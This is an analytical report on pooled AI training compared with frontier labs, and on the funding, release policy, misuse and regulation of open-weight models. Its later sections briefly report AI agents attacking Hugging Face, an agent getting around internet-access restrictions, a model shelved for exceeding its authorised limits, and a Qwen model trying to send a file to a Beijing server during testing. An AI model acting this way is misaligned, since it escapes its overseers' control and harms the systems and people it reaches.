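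### Five and a half years to parity

Epoch AI found that the largest pooled training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs were about 1,000 times larger but were growing fivefold a year. If both trends held, pooled runs would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

The gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year (20 ÷ 5), so a 1,000-fold gap closes in five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI's estimate is half a year longer, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold. Its figure of 1,000 is rounded, and the three pooled runs it compared with Grok 4 used 800 to 8,000 times less compute.

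In general:

years to parity = log(gap) ÷ log(pooled growth ÷ frontier growth)

| Pooled runs grow each year by | Frontier runs grow each year by | Starting gap | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 1,000-fold | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 2,000-fold | 5.5 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 6,000-fold | 6.3 |
| 20-fold | 4-fold | 1,000-fold | 4.3 |
| 20-fold | 6-fold | 1,000-fold | 5.7 |
| 14-fold | 5-fold | 1,000-fold | 6.7 |
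| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1,000-fold | 10.0 |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 1,000-fold | Never |

The 6,000-fold gap includes the sixfold efficiency penalty that Epoch AI extrapolates for 10,000 workers, and this penalty adds 1.3 years to the wait. Using either end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier growth, fourfold to sixfold a year, moves the date by less than a year. The growth rate of pooled runs matters much more. If it halves to tenfold a year, the wait doubles, and if it falls to fivefold, pooled runs never catch up. Even the past rate is uncertain, since a 600,000-fold rise is about 20-fold a year over four and a half years but only 14-fold over five.

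If pooled runs grew 20-fold every year for five years, they would be 3.2 million times larger, at about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year until the end of 2030, and chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, a 100-day run of that size would need about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The pool that trained Covenant-72B, the largest of the pooled runs described earlier, had about 0.002%.

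### Growth since 2024

The 20-fold rate is high in large part because the starting point was so small. If the 600,000-fold rise ended at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, it began at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about 40 minutes. Researchers can multiply their compute this quickly only once, when they move from a demonstration to a real model.

More recent growth looks slower. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect described in December 2024, used 6 × 10²² FLOP, and Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ in March 2026. That is an eightfold rise in 15 months, or about fivefold a year, which is no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the projects announced since March don't suggest a return to the earlier rate of 20-fold a year. At that rate, a pooled run would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. Pluralis-8B, the most prominent run of the summer, used less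 than a hundredth of that.

The other announcements are hard to count as progress in scale. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claimed that it had beaten Covenant AI's record in July 2025, when it trained a model with 107 billion weights over ordinary one-gigabit connections. But a model with more weights wasn't necessarily trained with more compute. The company said it had started training the model again in public and would release the new weights.

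At a September 2026 conference for users of Bittensor, the blockchain that hosted Covenant-72B, a team called Chutes announced a training run for a model with 8 billion weights on gaming cards. The run cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). If computing power cost the equivalent of $2 per H100-hour, the run took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. This is encouraging for low-cost training but is little evidence that pooled compute could overtake that of the labs.

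The gap between networks may also be wider than Epoch AI thought. It put Covenant AI's network, Templar, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, against 3 × 10²⁰ for a frontier data centre such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The settings that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B imply a much lower speed:

1. In each step, a contributor processed 192 pieces of text of 2,048 tokens each. Thirty steps make a round, so that is 11.8 million tokens per contributor per round.
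2. With the maximum of 20 contributors, the pool processed 236 million tokens per round.
3. At six operations per weight per token, a model with 72 billion weights needs 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP for that much text.
4. A round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, or 1,270 seconds, so the pool sustained about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Epoch AI's figure is 11 times higher. It is close to the combined rated speed of the contributors' chips in 8-bit arithmetic, which may be where it came from. The data-centre figure already assumes that chips run at 30% of their rated speed, so a like-for-like gap would be nearly 4,000-fold instead of 300-fold.

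Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026, a year after its release. But the closed labs rarely publish their training compute, so larger runs may have gone unreported. If the fivefold trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

The table compares computing power in H100 equivalents, based on the chips' rated speeds.

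| Hardware | Date | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B pool | May and June 2026 | About 40 |
| Covenant-72B pool | To March 2026 | About 360 |
| Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre | December 2025 | About 300,000 |
| OpenAI, all sites | End of 2025 | About 1.7 million |
| World stock of AI chips | End of 2025 | About 15.7 million |

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has overtaken New Carlisle as the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026). Jack Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while a modern frontier model uses tens to hundreds of thousands. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would compete with any model built with pooled compute, but his count for Covenant-72B matches Covenant AI's own.

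A single donor can already provide more computing power than the largest pool. In September 2026, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced an open training run on computing power from the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion weights per token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times as much as Covenant-72B took, but 1/200 of what Grok 4 took.

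### How large a pool could get

Epoch AI looked at the largest volunteer computing project, the largest cryptocurrency network and the world's stock of AI chips to judge how long training runs on pooled compute could keep growing.

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 and about a twenty-fourth of that used to train Grok 4.

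Folding@home peaked in spring 2020, when people joined to help research on Covid-19, and participation fell as the emergency passed. A company that wants to train a chatbot can't count on the same goodwill. Folding@home's work also split into independent pieces, as Leela's chess games did.

The comparison understates the potential of pools in one way, because home computers have improved since 2020. An RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has about a fifth of an H100's rated speed. A million of them would equal about 200,000 H100s, or two-thirds of New Carlisle's computing power, before any losses from slow connections. But few gamers own such a card, and nobody has yet combined even a thousand of them to train one model.

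Bitcoin has attracted far more hardware. One mining company estimated that capacity for a quintillion hashes per second costs $30 million to build (a hash is the calculation that miners race to perform). The network ran at about 943 times that speed, so its equipment was worth around $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. The same money would build an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

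Bitcoin shows that strangers will build a great deal of infrastructure if a protocol pays them. Bitcoin mining machines are useless for AI, because their chips can only compute hashes. The miners who bought them could expect to be paid in a currency with a large, established market. An AI pool would have to offer a comparable reward before anyone spent $30 billion on it.

Bitcoin miners can work almost independently, so it is easy to add another machine anywhere. But a $30 billion AI pool of small contributors would be less efficient than a single data centre that cost the same, and would train a weaker model.

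From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The 30-fold figure supports the lower estimate of Templar's speed, 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because Folding@home's peak is 30 times that but less than three times the higher estimate of 9 × 10¹⁷. If training runs also get longer, Epoch AI expects that training compute could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. It says that growth at the current rate could last three to six years.

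An estimate of three to six years seems too long. At 20-fold growth a year, pooled runs become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. Three to six years would fit growth of about fourfold a year, and at that rate pooled runs would fall further behind the frontier. Even if a pool kept growing 20-fold a year until it reached Bitcoin's scale, frontier runs would still be about 16 times larger by then.

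### Chips that are already there

The third comparison gives the highest upper limit on pooled compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted about 15.7 million H100 equivalents worldwide, and the largest data centre at the time held less than 2% of them. A pool that could borrow a few per cent of the world's chips would therefore rival that data centre. The worldwide total is based on sales and deliveries, so it doesn't show how heavily the chips are used.

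Most of these chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. They rent much of it out, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* lists several of them as suppliers to Anthropic and OpenAI. A pool would probably have to pay to use those chips.

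The other 29% is about 4.6 million H100 equivalents. If a tenth of that were idle at any moment and a pool could use all the idle capacity, the pool would have 460,000, more than New Carlisle has. A sixfold efficiency penalty would reduce that to the equivalent of about 76,000.

Idle chips are also harder to borrow than this suggests. An owner whose chips are free at night may need them back in the morning, and a cloud company that regularly has idle chips can lower its price until someone rents them. Covenant AI asked each contributor for at least eight B200s, which cost several hundred thousand dollars, and few people leave a machine like that unused. Pools may find more idle capacity among old chips that their owners no longer want, but those do less computation per unit of electricity.

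The share available to pools is probably shrinking as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled, and that Anthropic's probably grew even faster. If the leading labs started with 40% of the total and kept growing at fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have 53% after one year and 71% after two. Computing power outside the labs would only about double each year, which would leave little room for pools to grow 20-fold for long.

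### Paying for electricity and time

A pool of home computers doesn't have to buy hardware, because the owners already have. Brukhman adds that home computers incur no cooling costs, whereas facilities and cooling make up about half the cost of owning a data centre. Someone still has to pay for the electricity, though. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so running it at full power for 100 days takes 1,380 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $235 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a million cards, the electricity would cost about $235 million.

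Data-centre chips also get more work out of each watt. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips need a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts per H100 equivalent. Five RTX 5090s, which together roughly match one H100, draw almost 2,900 watts. Cheap or surplus electricity could make up for this in some places, as Brukhman suggests, but most people who own gaming cards pay household prices.

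Advocates therefore want to pay contributors. The Blockworks opinion article *A small group of tech giants are holding AI's future hostage* argues that BOINC, the software behind many volunteer computing projects, struggled because it gave people too little reason to take part, and that cryptocurrency tokens would give them more. Paying people makes sense when the hardware is expensive, but so far a good cause has attracted more computing power than tokens have. Folding@home's unpaid volunteers reached about 30 times the speed that Covenant AI's paid contributors sustained, although the two projects used different kinds of arithmetic.

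Bittensor is the best test of paying with tokens. Its separate networks, called subnets, work on different tasks and receive shares of its token, TAO. The number of new tokens fell from 7,200 a day to 3,600 in December 2025, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* gave a price of about $270 in April 2026, so a day's new tokens were worth just under $1 million.

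If Bittensor spent all of that on H100s at $2 an hour, it could rent about 20,000 of them, equal to 7% of New Carlisle's capacity. In practice, it divides the money among up to 128 subnets, most of which don't train language models. Bitcoin issues 450 new coins a day, worth about $40 million at $90,000 each. The comparison with Bitcoin therefore holds only if AI pools can increase their rewards at least 40-fold.

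BTC-ECHO also explains that a subnet receives new tokens only when more money flows into it than out. Its income therefore depends on investor demand for its token, which may have little to do with how well its model performs. A popular project could raise money quickly, before it had any customers, but could also lose its funding in the middle of a training run.

The arrangement can be fragile. On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing its model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a network that supposedly had no owner. According to Unchained, Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, which cut off the team's income.

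These are one side's claims, and The Defiant reports accusations from both. It is undisputed that the token's price fell from about $338 to $253 that evening, which cut the dollar value of pay for anyone earning TAO by a quarter.

Templar's subnet continued without Covenant AI. Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a model with a trillion weights. Training such a model would require 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it used every weight for every token and trained on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb. At Covenant-72B's sustained training speed, that would take about 48 years. A sparse model that used 32 billion weights per token could train on the same text in about a year and a half, so the plan isn't absurd, but the plan would need a much larger network to finish while the result was still useful.

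### What the advocates are building

Covenant AI aims to supply every stage of pooled training, with separate platforms for pre-training, renting chips and reinforcement learning, according to its *Checkpoint-One*. TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF* presents Covenant-72B as a challenge to the assumption that frontier AI requires huge clusters and tens of billions of dollars. But the model is on a par with Llama 2, so it isn't evidence against that assumption.

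Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis expect models that no contributor can copy to make open participation economically sustainable. Revenue from users would be a sounder basis than newly issued tokens. But customers will compare the pool's model with open-weight models they can download for free, so few would pay unless it beat Kimi K3.1 Pro or did something Kimi can't.

Prime Intellect has the clearest commercial success, though in a somewhat different business. It sells tools that let companies train their own AI agents on distributed hardware. It raised $130 million at a $1 billion valuation and reported annualised revenue of nearly $100 million, according to Under30CEO's *AI Infrastructure Race Heats Up With Prime Intellect's Raise*.

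*Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) describes how Prime Intellect's coding assistant directed over 2,000 agents, running on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, to rewrite its own software in two weeks. The company can make money from open models without training one that rivals the frontier. Nous Research, whose Psyche network trained Consilience, remains closer to the original idea of many owners building a model from scratch.

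Brukhman makes the most ambitious case. He recalls that sceptics first called decentralised training impossible, then too expensive and then too small to matter, and says that events proved them wrong each time. He is right about the first objection, but the objection about scale still stands. He cites Pluralis' run as proof that the method works at scale and says it used thousands of chips, whereas Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines.

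His case is stronger for specialised models, which a pool could train without overtaking the labs. A model for biology or materials science needs good data and expert knowledge, and perhaps a hundredth of the compute of a general frontier model. A pool of universities could plausibly provide that. Clark expects pooled training to supply many of the models that run on people's own devices while closed models dominate in the cloud, which also wouldn't require a pool to overtake the labs.

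### One training run or a whole lab

Matching a lab's largest training run is much easier than matching its total compute, because a pool could put all its chips into one model. If OpenAI used 5% of its 1.7 million H100 equivalents for its largest run, a pool with 85,000 could in theory match that run. With a sixfold efficiency penalty, the pool would need about 510,000.

Matching OpenAI's total would take 1.7 million, about 4,700 times the Covenant-72B pool. Matching the five best-equipped developers combined would take several million more. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing as it did in 2025, the pool would have to grow about fourfold a year to keep the ratio between them constant.

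Pooled compute may be better suited to experiments than to a final training run. Contributors could each test an idea on a small model without exchanging data over slow connections. Someone would still have to choose the experiments and combine the results, and experiments on large models would again require exchanging data over those connections.

Better methods for training across distant machines would help the labs as well. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a large developer could link its sites for a single 10-gigawatt training run. Such a developer has a few enormous sites instead of thousands of small ones and can afford dedicated fibre between them, so it loses less efficiency than a pool does. Epoch AI doesn't expect frontier companies to train over the ordinary internet, because they can build better networks.

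To overtake the labs by the end of 2030, pools would have to return to 20-fold growth and sustain it long after passing the size of Folding@home. They would also have to obtain tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips in competition with the labs. A sharp slowdown at the frontier would help, but probably only if its cause didn't also make investors lose interest in AI tokens. The chance that a pool matches even the largest single run by then is probably no more than one or two per cent.

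Pooled models can improve a great deal without catching up. If the compute used in pooled runs keeps growing fivefold a year from Covenant-72B, one will use as much as GPT-4 did around the middle of 2028. Better training methods would make that model stronger than GPT-4, but frontier runs would still use at least 1,000 times as much compute if they grew at the same rate.

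## Who will pay for open models, and whether they may be released

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says beats Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding. It kept the weights private (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), so the model counts as closed, however good it turns out to be. Whether open models reach the frontier therefore depends partly on whether the owners of the best models release the weights, and whether governments allow it.

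### Why a company gives weights away

Model weights are expensive to produce, but once they are released anyone can copy them for free. Reflection AI, an American start-up, used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks on the reinforcement learning for its first model, Beam, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). That is about 7 million chip-hours, or $28 million at an assumed $4 an hour. A hosting company that downloads Beam has to cover only the cost of running it. If Reflection charged 20 cents above running costs for every million tokens, it would have to sell about 140 trillion tokens to recover the cost of that one stage of training, and any host could undercut it by charging 10 cents above running costs.

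Giving weights away makes more sense for a company that earns its money from something else. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised by @IT (2026), Nvidia wants to sell chips, IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, and Alibaba and Google use their models to draw customers to their clouds. Google and Meta can also pay for models with advertising revenue. Tencent sells its rivals' models, DeepSeek and GLM, in its own marketplace, which OhmyNews compares to collecting tolls on the road into the cloud.

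Amazon can profit from a free model by renting out servers and through the AI chips it designs. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said in 2025 that open-weight models are expensive to develop and often lack a clear economic model. A year later, Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo.

Moonshot has no cloud or chip business to support it, and demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its computing power within days of the launch in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), argues that releasing the weights lets a company like Moonshot use servers that others have already paid for. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access to its own service, but it doesn't automatically earn money from users who go to another host, so it gains mostly influence from them.

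Developers have begun using licences to recover some of that money. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that companies may commercially use and modify the French developer Mistral's largest model, but must buy a separate licence to offer it as a service. RedMonk found that Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model. Anyone can still download these models, so they remain open-weight, but the licences move them further from open source.

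A company can also release weights to hurt its competitors, because few customers will pay a high price for a model when a similar one is free. In TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*, the analyst David Nicholson compared this to dumping, which means selling abroad below cost to capture a market. He gave no estimate of Moonshot's costs, and low prices could also come from an efficient model.

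Governments have their own reasons to pay. China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai with measures including a state fund of about $8 billion, according to RedMonk. The United States wants other countries to use American AI, and Reflection has already joined a US-brokered project in South Korea, as Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models* reports.

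### Companies that changed course

Meta released Llama models for three years, then kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026. It never published the weights of Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama it had announced. In August it released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and on 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Meta gave the open version extra safety training because outsiders can modify it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

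Alibaba reversed itself faster. It had always kept the largest models in its Qwen series, called Max, behind a paid service. On 19 July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which The Decoder calls the first Max model with public weights. By 11 November Alibaba had returned to its earlier policy, offering the next Max model, Qwen4-Max, only as a preview for paying subscribers. Its cloud business still needs customers, which gives it a reason to release weights, but having a reason doesn't guarantee that a company will do it.

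OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its language models after GPT-2. In July 2025 it indefinitely postponed a new open-weight model, saying it needed more safety tests. It released gpt-oss less than four weeks later but has kept its flagship models closed.

Even developers that do publish their weights often sell access first. The table covers the main releases of autumn 2026.

| Model | Announced or first on sale | Weights published | Delay |
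|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection's Beam | 5 October | 16 October | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 29 October | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1 December | 1 December | None |
| Qwen4-Max | 11 November | Not published | – |

RedMonk says that these delays have been getting longer overall, and that commercial reasons are replacing safety reviews as the cause. It says the delay is usually 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often over 100 days for American ones. Beam and Ergo are exceptions among the American models.

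Delaying the release of a model's weights adds directly to its lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index when Moonshot began selling it and 64 days behind when the company released the weights, so the business decision to wait accounted for nearly a fifth of the lag.

### New money in America and Europe

Large sums now go into American open models. Reflection, for example, has raised about $4.7 billion from investors including Nvidia, and has signed contracts worth over $7 billion with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius for GB300 chips until 2029. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company released the weights of its model Beam and the recipes for the later stages of its training. Beam has 501 billion weights and, in Reflection's own tests, reasons about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

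Reflection has promised to spend at least $2 billion more on chips than it has raised, and it also has to pay its staff, so it will need substantial revenue or more investors. Nvidia has a reason to keep funding Reflection even if Beam earns little, because some of Nvidia's investment will come back as chip sales. This arrangement could last as long as Nvidia's chips remain in demand.

Nvidia also publishes its own models, called Nemotron. PYMNTS reports that the payments company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are adapting Nvidia's models to read financial documents. These customers want a dependable model they can modify and don't necessarily need the best one.

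Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion weights. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run it. Amazon plans to train larger models. Of all the new entrants, it is the least likely to run out of money, but it could keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

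Mistral raised €3 billion in September in a round led by the chipmaker Samsung. Its Large 4 model has about a trillion weights. In a comparison that predates Ergo, Mistral says it scores higher than any other open-weight model from a Western company but lower than the best Chinese ones.

### Lambert's bet on Chinese funding

In May 2026 Nathan Lambert predicted that Chinese developers of open models would be the first to have trouble raising money, "as soon as later this year". In Interconnects he added that the effects would show in their models three to nine months later. He reasoned that only real revenue attracts more investment, and that demand for open models doesn't pay for them. *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings*, by weijinresearch, says open developers lack the funding loop that lets closed labs put customers' payments into the next model. That overstates the difference,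 since Moonshot and Z.ai also have paying customers, though they have to compete with every company that hosts their weights.

By early December the bet had not clearly come true. Moonshot released two leading models in four months and was reportedly preparing in July to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent can pay for models out of their other businesses. China's state fund supports four companies, which makes their sudden collapse less likely.

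A few signs could fit Lambert's prediction. DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices in October, which would reduce their margins if their costs had stayed the same. But MiniMax claimed a 70% cost reduction for its update, so its price cut may reflect greater efficiency. Moonshot ran short of chips in July because it had too many customers, which is less worrying than a lack of demand.

The wording also makes the bet hard to lose in 2026, because "as soon as" gives only the earliest date. If trouble began in December, Lambert would expect to see it in the models between March and September 2027. Alibaba's change of policy suggests that the lag could also grow in the meantime if well-funded companies stop publishing their best weights.

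### The White House and the open letter

Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, there were reports that the Trump administration had revived a plan to ban Chinese models. The White House then accused Moonshot of distilling Claude and suggested it might impose sanctions or bar American companies from using Chinese models. The same week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an administration adviser, replied that safety rules could end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

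On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from 25 companies. The letter, which Microsoft also published, argues that open-source software gave generations of American engineers a shared foundation and that open weights could do the same. It calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against abusive distillation instead of sweeping restrictions.

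Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and the number of signatories reached 235. Anthropic was the only one of the three leading closed labs that did not sign. OpenAI's public position had changed a lot in a few days. Its president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July that his company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and says a ban would achieve little, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He admits that a ban would shield companies like his from competition. He would prefer tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that reach authoritarian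 governments, and Anthropic wants action against industrial-scale distillation.

Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open models, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Anthropic does sell such access, and chip controls would also slow its Chinese competitors. Even so, its proposals would harm users of open models less than the ban the White House was considering.

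Members of Congress had already proposed narrow and broad bans. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would stop federal agencies from using AI made in China and other adversary countries, with some exceptions. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would prohibit all imports of Chinese AI technology, which could make it a crime for an American to download Kimi.

A ban on using Chinese models would not change how far they trail the frontier, though their developers could lose customers, which could slow later models. Lambert thinks bans on open models are unworkable. He argues that if one country forbids the release of models above some level of compute, another will eventually train and publish them, and the first country will get the models with less oversight. This argument is convincing for models well behind the frontier, which many organisations can afford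 to train, but weaker for the most expensive ones, because only a few companies in the United States and China can make them.

China may restrict some releases itself. In October it proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and limit tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If officials decide that publishing weights counts as exporting them, Chinese developers may have to weaken their models before release or keep them closed.

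### Misuse

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse a request, watch for suspicious customers or withdraw the model. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks attackers would gain far more than defenders. According to The Decoder, he argues that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a lag of four to eight months is far too short to prepare defences.

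Critics reply that making a biological or nuclear weapon takes materials and practical skill that no model supplies. That lowers the risk today, but it doesn't address Amodei's point about timing, because nobody can take back a model's weights after release if it later turns out to help people get those materials or skills.

Open models have a better record in computer security, where they also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It defended itself with Z.ai's GLM instead. This is only one case, but it shows that safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect.

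Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous while keeping its benefits by removing cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks before training, but keeping general programming. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed about twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results.

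Removing the data should work better for open weights than teaching a model to refuse. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. To restore a missing skill, they would have to find the data and train the model on it. The cost of doing this for K3.1 Pro is unknown, though the model's strong programming skills probably reduce it.

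Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this lets it release any model whose cyber capabilities don't exceed those of existing closed models. That limit rises as closed models improve, so Moonshot could still match their cyber capabilities a few months later.

### Concentration of power

If only a few companies hold the best models, those companies decide who may use the models, at what price and for what purpose. Governments can pressure the companies, and a foreign customer may have no way to object. Lambert expects governments and established institutions to conclude that very powerful AI can't be left to one or a few firms, to support open models as another way of governing it, and to find new ways to pay for them. Zuckerberg makes a similar argument about concentration, according to CNA's *Meta releases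 open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

The power that closed labs could gain is as serious a concern as misuse, and the harm could be just as hard to undo. A country or company that has built its work around a closed model can't easily switch to another, and a lab with a large lead might use its model to extend that lead. Open models reduce that dependence, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer or its government later decides.

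Users can also test open weights in isolation. In October the AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during such a test. Customers of a closed lab can't run its model on their own machines to look for this sort of behaviour. But a test may miss something a developer has hidden well, and James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, advises organisations to be careful with models whose origins they can't fully examine.

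Publishing a model's weights spreads the ability to use it much more widely than the ability to build the next one. Moonshot and Alibaba each decide alone whether to give the public another leading model, and Alibaba reversed its decision in about three months. People can keep using the open models they already have, but they still depend on a few companies for better ones.

Both arguments are compatible with releasing most models. They conflict when a model could help someone cause a catastrophe but is also too useful to leave with one owner. The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends regulating models by capability and risk, not by openness alone. This seems right, but it requires someone to test each model before release. Caution makes most sense in biology, where a mistake could kill many people and defences take longest to develop. In computer security, the evidence supports releasing models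 once defenders have had an equally capable one for a few months.

### Rules that rely on large data centres

A regulator who wants to test models before release first has to know that someone is training one. Many proposals use the amount of training compute as a warning sign, because a large training run needs a large, visible data center. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of such models can't use the exemptions for freely licensed models.

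Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run described earlier, used about a twentieth of that threshold. If pooled runs keep growing fivefold a year, one will cross it in early 2028. Regulators could still contact an organiser, since Covenant AI and Pluralis both decide whose machines may contribute. A network would be harder to regulate if it had no organiser and its contributors, spread across dozens of countries, each had too few chips to attract attention. Inspectors would have to trace chips and payments, or concentrate on the sites that distribute finished models.

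Some strong models that companies train in ordinary data centres already fall below compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the rule of six operations per weight per token. Further training takes even less compute, so a group that downloads an open-weight model and uses scattered machines to restore its skill at cyber attacks might need very little. Regulators will probably face this problem years before a pool trains its own frontier model.

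### If the closed labs stop

Open models could also catch up if the closed labs slow down. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it stopped more of its training when an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

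The lag shortened in this period, from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, but the pauses explain little of the change. Raschka measures K3.1 Pro's lag from 1 September, when Anthropic released a closed model with an equal score, so nothing OpenAI withheld after that date could affect the result. At most, the August pause delayed GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. If Astra would otherwise have appeared two weeks earlier, and if it scored high enough on that index, K3.1 Pro's lag would have been 76 days.

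Anthropic also kept advancing the frontier while OpenAI waited. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and its Fable 5.2 was the leading closed model by early December. A pause at one lab narrows the score gap only if that lab would have set the next record.

Any effect on the lag will appear later. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have reached a certain score in October, but no closed model reaches it until December. An open model that reaches the same score in February will look two months behind instead of four, even though OpenAI had the ability all along.

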